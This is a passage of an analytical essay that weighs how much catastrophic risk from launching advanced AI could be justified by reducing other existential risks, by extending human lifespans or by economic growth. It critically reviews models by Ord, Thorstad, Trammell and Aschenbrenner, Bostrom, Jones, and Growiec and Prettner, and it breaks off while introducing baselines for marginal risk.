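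Natural risk alone therefore justifies accepting very little risk from AI. Even if natural risk were as high as the generous upper bound from humanity's survival record, an AI system with a 1 percent risk of catastrophe would be far too dangerous to build as protection against asteroids and volcanoes.

We can also compare each group's estimate of AI risk with its estimate of all other risks. On Ord's figures, AI would add more risk this century than it could remove, because it adds 10 percent and could remove at most 8.7 percent. On the tournament experts' figures, AI would offset its own risk only if it removed every other danger. The superforecasters, who worry least, come closest to a case for going ahead, because AI would offset its own 0.38 percent risk if it removed about 63 percent of the other 0.6 percent.

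That last result is weak because subtracting one median from another gives only a rough idea of what forecasters think about the remaining risk. The superforecasters' separate medians for nuclear war and engineered pandemics add up to 0.084 percent. If AI could prevent only those two, it would be a bad trade by their estimates too.

The formula also assumes that the alternative to AI is to do nothing. If safer measures would remove a fraction g of the other risk, the right-hand side becomes 1 − (1 − g)R. In the 5 percent example, removing 30 percent of the other risk this way would lower the break-even p from 2.6 percent to about 1 percent, and removing half would lower it to zero.

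EA Forum's *Time of perils* lists seven reasons why the researcher Carl Shulman expects existential risk to approach zero within a few centuries. Two depend directly on AI: well-behaved systems would block badly behaved ones, and AI police could enforce bans on weapons of mass destruction. He also mentions cheap detectors, barriers and sterilisation to stop germs, and small local supply chains that could regrow after a disaster. Nobody has shown that these measures require superintelligence. AI might deliver them sooner, and its benefit would then be the risk avoided in the years saved.

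A related option is differential technological development, which means developing protective technologies before dangerous ones. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) suggests that several years of this could be quite valuable if transformative AI is close.

The remaining assumption, that a successful launch leaves no lasting danger, may be the hardest to defend. *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) argues that the fundamental problem with superintelligence is the power it would provide, including easier ways to create dangerous technologies. This would be a problem even if humans never lost control of the system. If misuse of that power adds a 2 percent risk after a successful launch, the break-even p in the 5 percent example falls from 2.6 to about 0.6 percent.

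### One in 10,000 per model

An exchange on the EA Forum shows how someone might apply this reasoning to actual systems. Joseph Miller had posted about why he was working with PauseAI, an organisation that advocates a global moratorium on AI development (EA Forum, *PauseAI*). Another user asked what level of risk would be low enough to end a pause. Miller answered that, given the benefits, he would accept about a one-in-10,000 chance of extinction for each new model in OpenAI's GPT series. He guessed that GPT-5, then unreleased, carried about that much risk, and he was willing to see it released before a pause began.

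The main benefits Miller had in mind were a cure for ageing and a reduction in other existential risks, for which he quoted Ord's estimates. On those estimates, the limit is easy to defend for a single model, because a model with a one-in-10,000 risk offsets its own risk by removing only about 0.1 percent of the non-AI danger.

But Miller doubted that AI would do even this at first. He thought AI progress would more likely increase the risk from pandemics and other human-made dangers before reducing it, which would make f negative for the early models. Reducing the risk of nuclear war might take several more GPTs, each with its own one-in-10,000 chance of extinction.

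Another user called the figure "wild", since one in 10,000 of eight billion people is 800,000 expected deaths, even without counting future generations. A third replied that comparisons between existential risks always involve enormous numbers of lives, so the headline figure was not very useful. That reply is partly right, because removing 0.1 percent of Ord's non-AI risk would save about 700,000 lives in expectation, if each of those catastrophes killed everyone. Still, the release would cause 800,000 deaths in expectation, and a speculative benefit of the same size does not offset them until somebody has a reason to expect it. Miller himself wanted a concrete plan for using AI against these dangers before accepting a higher risk.

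A fourth user thought that 800,000 was far too low because a model could also cause smaller disasters. This user applied a statistical distribution of deaths in wars and calculated 68 million expected deaths. The calculation is unsound because the distribution, as applied, has a minimum of 25 million deaths, which assumes that releasing the model would certainly kill at least that many people. But the user is still right that a limit on extinction risk does not limit the harm from smaller catastrophes.

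The same user argued that Ord's numbers were many orders of magnitude too high, and put the extinction risk from nuclear war at about six in a trillion per year. Over a century, that is more than a million times lower than Ord's estimate, although his covers more than extinction. Someone who accepted such figures would see almost no value in AI as protection against extinction, and could justify its risks only by other benefits.

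### Why it matters how long the danger lasts

The break-even calculation covers a single century, but most of what people hope to protect lies beyond it. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, extended a model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski that includes later centuries. In its simplest form, each century of human existence has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then

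v(1 − r) / r

The future is worth only four centuries like this one if the risk is 20 percent per century, but 999 such centuries if the risk is 0.1 percent.

Thorstad used the model to question the common belief that higher existential risk makes reducing it more important. In the model, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 0.1v whether the risk falls from 20 to 18 percent or from 2 to 1.8 percent. The larger cut is ten times as likely to prevent extinction this century, but the survivors can expect a future only a tenth as long, so the two effects cancel. If later centuries are more valuable, the same proportional cut is worth less when risk is higher. For example, if each century's value grows with the square of the number of centuries, the cut is worth 4.5v at a 20 percent risk and about 50,000v at 0.2 percent.

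The time of perils offers pessimists a way out, because a high risk now is compatible with a long future if the danger soon passes. But it has to pass quickly and leave very little risk behind. Thorstad calculates what a one-tenth cut in this century's risk is worth if the risk is 20 percent per century until the danger ends:

| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
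|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

If the risk stays at 20 percent per century for 50 centuries, humanity will almost certainly not survive to enjoy the safety that follows, so the final risk level hardly matters. Thorstad compares this to a person with a 20 percent daily chance of dying. If the danger lasts a weekend, it makes sense to spend heavily on surviving it. If it lasts a year, the person will almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time left.

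Thorstad's question is how much effort to put into reducing risk, but the same model also shows how much AI risk a safer future could justify. Take Ord's 8.7 percent as the risk per century from everything except AI, and keep the assumption that all centuries are equally valuable:

| Without AI | After a successful launch | Highest acceptable AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| 8.7% for one century, then 0.1% | 0.1% at once | 9% |
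| 8.7% for two centuries, then 0.1% | 0.1% at once | 16% |
| 8.7% forever | 0.1% for one century, then 8.7% again | 9% |
| 8.7% forever | Half as much, forever | 52% |
| 8.7% forever | 0.1% forever | 99% |

If today's danger would soon pass anyway, AI can save humanity only from the dangerous years that remain. If the danger would never pass, almost any gamble that might end it looks worthwhile. Anyone who cites the time of perils to justify a large AI risk must therefore believe that only AI will end it. Someone who expects better government or vaccines to end it should accept much less risk from AI. The difference between 9 and 99 percent comes entirely from assumptions about future centuries, for which there is very little evidence.

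### Wisdom, space and superintelligence

Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting a large and lasting fall in risk. Sagan and Ord hope humanity will become wiser, but say little about how this would happen or how much it would reduce the danger. Greater unity, for example, would encourage governments to protect everyone instead of only their own citizens. But China and India each already have over 15 percent of the world's population, so a world government would be responsible for less than seven times as many people as either country's government is now. Even for a country with 5 percent, the increase would be only twentyfold. Thorstad thinks the necessary fall in risk is orders of magnitude larger.

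Space settlement would mainly protect against natural disasters, since an asteroid is unlikely to hit two planets in quick succession. Ord estimates natural risk at only one in 10,000 per century, so removing all of it would barely change his estimate of total risk. Thorstad finds it hard to believe that a superintelligent machine able to take over the Earth would be "stymied by a few stubborn Martian colonists". People spread across many star systems might have years of warning before a catastrophe reached them, but settling those systems would take millennia.

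Thorstad's argument in *High risk, low reward* explicitly leaves aside the possibility that superintelligent AI could end the time of perils by putting civilisation under a single authority able to manage the risks. Discussing a separate paper, *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, Thorstad questions whether AI systems could keep improving themselves at an accelerating rate for long enough to produce a sudden break with the past. If they could not, the result might resemble the growth of the human population between 1800 and 2000, which was impressive but not discontinuous. This is a reason to doubt that safety would arrive abruptly, but very capable systems might still provide it after decades of steadier progress.

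In the forum discussion of *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, some readers thought Thorstad was too pessimistic about human efforts in general. One pointed out that engineers routinely cut failure rates by factors of thousands in building aircraft and computers, and saw no reason why civilisation should be harder to make reliable. This reader also objected to assuming any constant risk, since even at one in 10,000 per century, the chance of lasting ten billion years is practically zero. Thorstad replied that a real chance of surviving forever requires the risk to keep falling fast enough, so somebody has to explain what would make it do so.

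Another reader argued that because humanity has survived for a very long time, the risk must once have been low, and if it is high now, a return to low risk is no stranger than a permanent rise. Others answered that the risk might oscillate, or jump occasionally and stay at its new level. The reader conceded that overlooking oscillation was a large mistake, but still thought that such general considerations could not justify near-certainty that the danger will last. That seems right, though they can't justify much confidence that it will end either. The best attempt to supply the missing explanation comes from economics.

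### Getting rich enough to be careful

Trammell and Aschenbrenner begin with a simple model in which the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology. This makes all the risk a state risk:

cumulative risk = sum over all technology levels of (hazard rate × years spent there)

Suppose humanity must pass through five dangerous levels before reaching safety, each with a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe per year. Spending 20 years at each level gives a total chance of catastrophe of 9.5 percent, while spending ten years at each reduces it to 4.9 percent. Faster progress may raise the risk in the short term by bringing the next dangerous level forward, but it still reduces the total. Works in Progress' *Securing posterity* argues on similar grounds that growth is safer than stagnation.

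This model offers no reason to expect safety at the end. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore add a planner who can give up some consumption to reduce risk. Let A be the level of technology, measured by how much people could consume, and x the share of this that they do consume. Actual consumption is Ax, and

hazard rate = δ × A^α × x^β

where δ, α and β are positive constants. Better technology is more dangerous if x stays the same, and giving up consumption makes it safer. The model requires β to be greater than both α and 1. Because β exceeds α, a society that kept its old standard of living and spent all its new wealth on safety would face less risk than before.

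In this model, a poor society gives up nothing for safety, because its people badly need what they could consume. As they grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and their lives become more valuable, so they give up a growing share of their potential income for safety. The hazard rate rises and then falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the pattern in which pollution first rises with national income and later declines.

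Whether humanity has any chance of surviving forever depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people consume more, which economists measure with a parameter called γ (gamma). If γ is 1, doubling someone's consumption halves the value of a little extra consumption. If γ is 1 or less, catastrophe is certain to happen eventually, even under the best policy, because the hazard rate falls too slowly or not at all. Survival is possible if γ is above 1, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite macroeconomic evidence that it is.

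Their simulation sets γ at 1.5 and economic growth at 2 percent a year. It starts in 1949, when the superpowers first became able to fight a nuclear war, and treats 2024 as the present. In the simulation, the hazard rate is 0.1 percent a year today and peaks about 25 years from now, and the chance of surviving forever from today is about 65 percent. The chosen values are partly illustrative, so these results are not a forecast.

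Jumping ahead ten years in this simulation raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. The four-premise argument includes no such estimate of how much speed helps. If an AI system moved all technology forward by ten years, but the chance of catastrophe at launch were above about 1.1 percent, humanity would be less likely to survive than if nobody had built it.

### How far growth answers Thorstad

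Thorstad had criticised an earlier version of the model, which Aschenbrenner published alone in 2020, on three grounds. In the model, consumption drove the risk, whereas most pessimists fear technologies such as engineered viruses and AI. Safety technology can also be dangerous, since a system that can push an asteroid away from the Earth could push one towards it. Finally, the model assumed that society spends the right amount on safety, although each country would prefer to let others pay.

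Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe that their newer model is robust to Thorstad's criticism. It addresses his complaint about consumption, since technology now raises the hazard directly. But it doesn't resolve the problem of dangerous safety technology, because it assumes that β exceeds α, meaning that new wealth can buy more safety than new technology takes away. They acknowledge that if this were false, catastrophe would be unavoidable unless consumption fell to zero. They also concede that bad policy could overturn their result, and mention work by Shulman and Elliott Thornley arguing that actual policy is far from optimal.

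The model also doesn't produce the quick fall in risk that Thorstad asked for. With the values in the simulation, the hazard rate eventually declines by only 0.4 percent a year, so it would take about 12 centuries after the peak to reach 0.1 percent per century. Humanity still has a good chance of surviving because the risk falls throughout those centuries, instead of staying at 20 percent and then dropping suddenly. This gradual decline is more plausible than the pattern Thorstad's table assumes, and it gives people a strong reason to reduce risk now. But it gives them less reason to gamble on AI, since growing wealth and stricter regulation reduce the danger anyway.

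### Faster growth and the case against a pause

The results are less clear for transition risks. Faster progress can increase these risks if experiments are more dangerous when laboratories run them at the same time.

A good policy response can outweigh this effect in the model. Suppose that halving the risk from an experiment requires everyone to halve their consumption while it lasts. Running two experiments in sequence requires this sacrifice twice, but running them at the same time requires it only once, so faster progress reduces the total sacrifice needed for safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that this assumption makes sense for monitoring sewage for new diseases, which protects against many experiments at once, but not for safety equipment that every laboratory has to buy. Training a powerful AI system looks more like the second case, at least where each new model needs its own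 tests and safeguards.

In the December 2025 version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate which minimises risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". 2PM's business blog, *Strategy* (2026), takes this to mean that pausing merely prolongs humanity's exposure to danger. Yet 2PM also quotes a passage in which Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that permanent stagnation can lower transition risk by avoiding advanced experiments altogether. Their argument is also about the speed of technology in general. Stopping work on one dangerous kind of AI while continuing research on vaccines and clean energy is a different policy, and they accept well-targeted measures that do little to slow broader progress.

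Speeding up only some technologies can be disastrous even in their framework. In one of their examples, the hazard rate is A × x, where x now stands for safety tools and policies that improve at a fixed pace over time, whatever happens to A. Humanity has about a 14 percent chance of surviving forever if A grows like the square root of time, but no chance if A grows like time to the power of 1.5. AI could cause this imbalance by making biological research much faster while governments took as long as before to pass laws and build vaccine factories.

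A commenter on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* argued that if the present risk is low and the peak ahead is very high, as it might be with AI, rushing through the peak may be worse than staying at the present level. The argument depends on the size of the present risk, which Ord's one in six doesn't measure because it mostly reflects technologies he expects later in the century. If today's technology carried a risk of 1 percent per century, freezing it forever would still eventually be fatal, but a 50-year pause would add only about 0.5 percentage points of risk. If AI would otherwise carry Ord's 10 percent risk, the pause would offset that addition by lowering the AI risk to about 9.5 percent.

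## Ordinary deaths as the background risk

If other existential risks are small, reducing them justifies little risk from AI. The case for accepting that risk is much stronger if AI might also prevent ordinary deaths. About 170,000 people die every day, and without a medical revolution everyone now alive will die. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* treats these deaths as the background risk. The AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares had argued in a 2025 book that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom answers that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". On this view, launching superintelligence is more like risky heart surgery than Russian roulette, because the patient will die without the operation.

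The paper takes a person-affecting view, counting only the interests of people who already exist. For them, a one-percentage-point risk of extinction means 80 million expected deaths, about as many as die from ordinary causes in 15 months.

### Forty years or 1,400

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching now and never launching. World life expectancy is about 73 and the median age a little over 30, so an average person has roughly 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, Bostrom assumes that medicine will hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. If p is the probability that the launch kills everyone at once, launching gives people more expected years when

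(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any p below 97.1 percent. If life after a successful launch is also better, the limit rises further. Let m₀ and m₁ be the yearly death rates before and after the launch, and q₀ and q₁ the quality of a year of life before and after. The condition becomes

p < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

| Years left after a successful launch | Limit if life is no better | If twice as good | If ten times as good |
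|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

The second row is for readers who doubt that anyone will stop ageing. Bostrom regards 1,400 years as conservative because superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections, but nobody has extended a human life by even a tenth of that. A successful launch also might not deliver the long lifespan. If there is a one-in-ten chance that it would, and people otherwise still have 40 years left, the limit is 77 percent. If the chance is one in 100, the limit is 25 percent.

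### Launching later instead of never

A patient can also postpone the operation until surgeons improve. Bostrom therefore lets the launch risk fall by a fixed proportion each year and looks for the date that gives people now alive the most expected years. This is the timing rule for existential risk with a person's own chance of dying, 1 in 40 a year, in place of humanity's. Waiting stops paying when

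p = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

where r is the rate at which safety research removes the remaining risk. (A fall of 10 percent a year corresponds to a continuous rate of 0.105.) The delays below are Bostrom's, and the tolerable risks follow from the formula:

| Launch risk removed per year | Tolerable risk at launch | Best delay if the risk starts at 50% | If it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None | None |
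| 1% | 69% | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

A 97 percent probability of catastrophe is tolerable only if safety research achieves nothing. If research removes a tenth of the risk each year, the highest tolerable probability is 19 percent. The best delay is short when research is very fast, because the work is soon finished, and also when it is very slow, because waiting reduces the risk very little.

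Bostrom then adds three complications in turn. These are the results when research removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year:

| Model | Best delay from 20% | From 50% | From 95% | Risk at launch, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years | 19% |
| With 3% discounting | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 17.4 years | 15% |
| Also, life becomes twice as good | None | 6.7 years | 12.8 years | 25% |
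| Also, risk aversion | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 14.1 years | 21% |

**Discounting** means valuing a year of life less the further off it is. At 3 percent a year, a 1,400-year life expectancy is worth about 33 years of life today, and a 40-year one about 18. Centuries of extra life therefore lose most of their value, while the immediate danger of dying at launch is not discounted, so the now-or-never limit falls from 97 to 44 percent.

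The prospect of a better life after launch favours launching earlier, but only up to a point. Even if that life were infinitely good, someone facing a 50 percent risk of being killed by the launch should still wait about 3.6 years, because they have to survive the launch to enjoy it.

**Risk aversion** here means that extra years matter less to someone who already expects many. Bostrom observes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubles their remaining lifespan or kills them. The paper uses a curvature of 0.26, a typical estimate from health economics. With that value, a life 35 times as long is about 14 times as good. This lengthens most delays, but less than one might expect.

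A more serious problem is that the model assumes a constant death rate. A yearly risk of 1 in 40 gives the right average lifespan but puts too many of the deaths in the next few years. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year. That is 0.8 percent of eight billion people, while the model implies 2.5 percent. The harm from a short delay depends on how many people die during it, so Bostrom's model overstates that harm about threefold. Putting the actual rate into the formula lowers the tolerable risk from 19 percent to about 6 percent. If the risk starts at 50 percent, the best delay grows from nine years to nearly 20, or slightly less because the same people become more likely to die as they age. The 97 percent figure does not change, since it depends only on average lifespans.

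### A pause at the end, and medicine without superintelligence

Safety research may speed up once researchers have the finished system to study, and slow down again after they have solved the easier problems. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, the system is ready now and its risk falls at a yearly rate of 70 percent for about four months, 25 percent for the next year, 5 percent for five years and 2 percent after that. If the risk starts at 50 percent, the best pause is 1.3 years, ending when the rate drops to 5 percent. The risk at launch is about 26 percent.

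This is why Bostrom advises developers to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that they should reach the capability quickly and then pause before deploying it. In a similar scenario where the system would normally be five years away but developers could build it immediately, the best plan would be to build it at once, pause for 1.3 years, and launch 3.7 years early.

Tests can help decide how long the pause should be. Bostrom imagines repeating a test as a system gets safer. A system with a 20 percent risk fails the test 20 percent of the time. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait and cuts the average risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 percent. In another, it shortens the wait by two years and raises the risk from 15.4 to 16.9 percent, because good results justify launching sooner. A regulator who judged testing only by the risk at launch would count the second case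 as a failure, although people are better off on Bostrom's measure.

Medical progress from other sources would weaken the case for hurrying. Suppose that ordinary medicine, perhaps with the help of narrower AI, cut the death rate to 1 in 1,400 before the launch. In the scenario where the system is ready now, the best pauses would change as follows:

| Launch risk at the start | Current death rate in the model (1 in 40) | 1 in 1,400, with 3% discounting | 1 in 1,400, with 1.5% discounting |
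|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 5.1 years |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 14.9 years |
| 80% | 6.3 years | 18.0 years | 33.8 years |

Bostrom assumes that life after the launch is twice as good and that people are impatient for it, so they would still launch eventually. Even before the treatments arrive, Bostrom thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years for a much safer launch if people were confident that age-related decline would slow by 90 percent within five years, since most of them could expect to live to see the launch. Anyone who uses ordinary deaths to justify a high AI risk therefore has to explain why medicine needs superintelligence rather than just more research and better tools.

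If death rates change suddenly around that time, Bostrom expects them to rise. New treatments need long trials, whereas nearly finished AI systems might quickly help people make biological weapons or push countries towards war.

### Why 97 percent is not a recommended limit

The 97 percent figure is the risk at which launching today is no better than never launching. Such a risk may still be unacceptable if people can launch later instead. In Bostrom's models, immediate launch is best at a starting risk of 95 percent only if safety research is almost useless.

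Bostrom's models leave out future generations and "arcane" matters such as whether digital minds have moral status, and Bostrom states that the analysis does not on its own imply any particular policy. The version on Bostrom's website says it "becomes clear" that life expectancy is higher if superintelligence comes reasonably soon, while the version posted for online discussion says it "becomes plausible". The weaker wording fits the models better, because the result depends on a lifespan that nobody has shown to be possible.

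Nobody controls the launch date, either, and Bostrom lists many ways an attempted pause could go wrong. It might come too early and discredit later ones, move the work into military programmes, or let computing power accumulate so that progress was explosive when it resumed. Bostrom also considers a rule allowing deployment only once a system meets a safety standard. This might be better in theory than an outright ban, but he doubts that anyone could specify the criteria precisely enough.

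### Who gains from haste, and who agreed to it

People who are old or ill have the most to gain from an early launch, and an average over the whole population hides the conflict between their interests and those of the young and healthy. If someone has a 10 percent chance of dying each year, and the launch risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth annually, the same formula implies that this person should wait only about four months and accept a 48 percent risk. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the death rate that Bostrom assumes a successful launch would bring. Another year's delay would barely reduce the 20-year-old's expected lifespan, so in terms of lifespan alone it is worth waiting as long as research is making the launch any safer.

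Bostrom acknowledges the conflict and argues that giving priority to the worst off favours an earlier launch, because sick, old and poor people have less to lose and many of them cannot wait. Someone could object that a person who has had 70 good years has a weaker claim than a child who might never get them. Bostrom replies that a life seems complete by old age only because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which rejuvenation would remove. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life to have excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value their lives, but it doesn't show that they would risk their grandchildren's lives to extend them.

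The surgery analogy also leaves out consent. A patient decides whether to have an operation, and that decision puts only the patient at risk. A launch would expose everyone to the risk, including people who would refuse it. Showing that the gamble raises their life expectancy is not the same as getting their permission. Hansson's suggestion that others may impose a risk as part of a fair exchange helps Bostrom, because nearly everyone wants to avoid disease and ageing. But a developer would still have to show that people everywhere would receive the treatments, and that the young are not bearing a risk mainly for the benefit of the old.

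A launch also differs from surgery in that it puts everyone at risk together. If surgeons performed eight billion separate operations with a 20 percent death rate, 6.4 billion patients would survive, whereas a launch with the same risk has a 20 percent chance of killing everyone. Each person faces the same odds in both cases, so a calculation based on individual lifespans treats the two as equal. Growiec and Prettner (2026) argue in *The Economics of p(doom)* that humanity can make up for individual deaths through reproduction but cannot recover from extinction, so people may reasonably accept a larger risk of their own death than of everyone's.

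### The same author on people who do not yet exist

*Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom's best-known paper on delay, reached almost the opposite conclusion. It considered how many people could live if humanity settled other star systems. Because galaxies last for billions of years, a year's delay loses only a tiny fraction of that potential, while extinction loses all of it. Bostrom calculated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. If the future lasts a billion years and each year is equally valuable, ten million years is 1 percent of the total.

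The two papers can reach different conclusions without disagreeing about any fact. Suppose again that the launch risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year. With Bostrom's death rate, people now alive do best if the launch comes after nine years, when the risk has fallen to 19 percent. Someone who wants to maximise the chance that humanity has a long future counts only the extinction risk during the wait. If that risk is one in 87,000 a year, the "likely" upper bound on natural risk, the best delay is about 80 years, and the risk at launch is roughly one in 9,000. Even if other dangers raised the background risk to 0.1 percent a year, the best delay would be about 38 years.

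Delay matters much less on the impersonal view than on the person-affecting view because ordinary deaths do not reduce the number of people who eventually benefit. On the impersonal view, possible future people also count, so someone born during the delay can enjoy the long life that someone else missed. On the person-affecting view, that does not compensate the person who died. Most people now alive would die during an 80-year delay, so the plan that is best for humanity's future would be a disaster for them. *Astronomical Waste* already noted that someone who cared only about existing people would have more reason to favour speed.

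Few people hold either view in its pure form. A strict person-affecting view seems to allow people now alive to take any risk with the world after they die, while a strict impersonal view would permit billions of deaths for a minute improvement in safety. A compromise is hard to find because future people could so greatly outnumber present ones. If Earth alone could support another 10¹⁷ lives, as Kent supposed, and each counted for a thousandth as much as a present life, the future lives would still outweigh the present ones by more than 10,000 to one. Anyone who gives future people more than a token weight will therefore usually accept only a much lower risk than Bostrom's 2026 paper suggests is tolerable.

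### How much risk economic growth is worth

AI might also make people richer, and economists have asked how much extinction risk would be a fair price for this. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that raises consumption by 10 percent for every year it runs and carries a 1 percent chance of extinction each year. Society should keep running it until

v = g / δ

where g is the growth rate, δ (delta) is the yearly extinction risk, and v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Jones puts a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and consumption per person at about $40,000, so v is about 6 today. With g at 10 percent and δ at 1 percent, society should stop when v reaches 10.

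How soon this happens depends on γ, which is higher the faster extra consumption loses its value.

| γ | Years of running the AI | Consumption at the end | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic utility) | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, g/δ is 5. That is below 6, so society should never switch the AI on, whichever of these values γ has.

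Wealth justifies so little risk in the last two rows because utility has a ceiling when γ is above 1. In Jones's version with γ at 2, utility is 6 today and could never exceed 7, even with infinite consumption. Immediate infinite wealth would therefore justify at most a 14 percent chance of extinction, compared with staying at today's standard of living forever. A longer life can justify more risk because it adds years of utility, not just more goods. Jones (2025) reports in slides from November that even with γ at 3, people would accept a 25 percent risk if AI halved death rates. Jones explains that death from cancer and death from AI are equally bad for the person who dies, so only the total risk matters.

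Growiec and Prettner find a much lower limit. In their model, a benevolent planner decides whether to let AI take over the economy. If the AI shares human goals, growth rises from 1.75 to 30 percent a year, and if it does not, everyone dies immediately. With a 3 percent discount rate and γ (which they call θ) at 1.5, the planner should go ahead only if the risk is below 0.28 percent. (One sentence in the paper misprints this as 0.0028 percent.) The limit is about 0.001 percent at γ = 2 and 45 percent at γ = 1, and at γ = 0.7 the planner should accept any risk short of certainty.

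The 0.28 percent limit also depends on the value assigned to being alive. Growiec and Prettner give death a utility of zero and assume that life is worth nothing at a minimum level of consumption. Their results fit a present standard of living about 47,000 times that minimum, which makes a year of life worth about 430 times a year's consumption, compared with 6 times in Jones's model. Replacing their figure with Jones's, and changing nothing else, raises the limit from 0.28 to about 16 percent. Regulators should therefore not treat 0.28 percent as robust, even if they agree that γ is 1.5.

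Discounting has an equally odd effect. The same planner would accept *certain* extinction as long as it came at least 196 years after the takeover, because at a 3 percent discount rate everything after that date has only 0.28 percent of the weight of the whole future. The limit thus gives almost no protection to people born two centuries from now, even though it looks strict for people now alive.

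Growiec and Prettner's limit therefore differs from Bostrom's largely because they expect different benefits from AI. Growiec and Prettner's planner gains only consumption, which soon stops mattering much, while Bostrom's patient gains centuries of life. Growiec and Prettner accept that lower death rates would favour the gamble, but note that AI might also create new ways to die.

Spending a lot to reduce a risk can be worthwhile even when the risk is worth taking. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) calculates that avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. In most of the paper's scenarios, spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year on reducing AI risk is justified, even without giving any weight to future generations.

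### Never building it, and gambling for everyone

Bostrom's figures are strongest as an argument against a permanent ban. Even with 3 percent discounting and no improvement in the quality of life, people now alive would do better with an immediate launch at a 40 percent risk than with no launch ever. The impersonal view also favors launching over a permanent ban at moderate levels of risk if humanity could achieve most of its potential only with superintelligence, because giving up superintelligence forever might then itself be an existential catastrophe. Even Yudkowsky, in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, says he and Soares would consider it "a great tragedy" if humanity never created smarter-than-human minds.

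But Yudkowsky denies that the choice is between gambling now and losing the benefits forever, since people could take the time to do the job properly. Much therefore depends on whether a pause would end. Suppose a short pause would cut the launch risk from 20 to 10 percent but might turn into a permanent ban. Using Bostrom's lifespan figures and ignoring deaths during the pause, the pause is worthwhile if its chance of becoming permanent is below about 11 percent. Two people who accept every other number in the model could reasonably disagree about the pause if one thinks governments rarely lift bans and the other expects competition to end any pause.

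Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, attacks a different justification for the gamble in *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, September 2026). This justification rests on total utilitarianism, the view that the best action produces the greatest sum of wellbeing. If AI systems could feel far more pleasure than humans from the same resources, this view would favour giving nearly everything to them. Hendrycks fears that utilitarians at AI companies might then accept a risk of human extinction for the sake of an enormous population of happy machines. The article cites the researcher Andrew Critch's own estimate, not a survey, that about 10 percent of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI would be morally superior.

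Hendrycks's criticism applies fairly directly to impersonal reasoning like that in *Astronomical Waste*, but not to the values in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which counts only people now alive and leaves out digital minds. Impersonal reasoning makes people extremely cautious if human extinction would end all intelligent life, but much less so if they think AI systems could carry on something just as valuable. The criticism is therefore partly about whether a threshold covers human extinction or only the loss of all intelligent life.

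A commenter in *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, an EA Forum discussion of the article, objected that Hendrycks assumes impartiality is wrong because it leads to a conclusion people dislike. The commenter pointed out that slave owners would also have disliked what impartiality implied about slavery. Hendrycks's alternative is to care more about people closer to oneself, and someone asked in another reply whether this would also justify favouring one's own sex or race. These are fair objections to the moral theory, but they do not answer the article's complaint that a small group should not gamble with everyone's future.

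That complaint applies equally to a gamble for longer human lives. Growiec and Prettner think that a few political leaders and company heads will probably decide whether to deploy transformative AI, and that these people's careers suggest an unusual tolerance for risk. In their model, a planner with γ = 1 accepts a risk about 160 times larger than a planner with γ = 1.5 does. If the decision-makers are like the first planner and most of the public is like the second, the decision-makers could sincerely believe they are acting in everyone's interest while taking a risk most people would refuse.

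## Choosing the baseline for the risk an AI system adds

Anyone deciding whether to deploy an AI system needs to know how much danger it would add, and the answer depends on what they compare it with. The baseline is the situation without the system or decision under judgement, and

added risk = P(catastrophe if deployed) − P(catastrophe in the baseline)

Risk analysts call this difference the marginal risk. The baseline is fairly clear when the choice is between launching the first superintelligent system and launching none. But most developers release one model after another when similar models already exist, so "without the system" can mean several things.

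### One model, six answers

Suppose a developer has built a model that helps biologists design experiments. Companies that make DNA to order also plan to use it to screen orders for dangerous sequences. The catastrophe is an engineered pandemic from which civilisation never recovers. If the developer deploys the model, the chance of such a pandemic within ten years is 1 percent. All the numbers are invented.

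| Baseline | What it assumes | Risk in the baseline | Added risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
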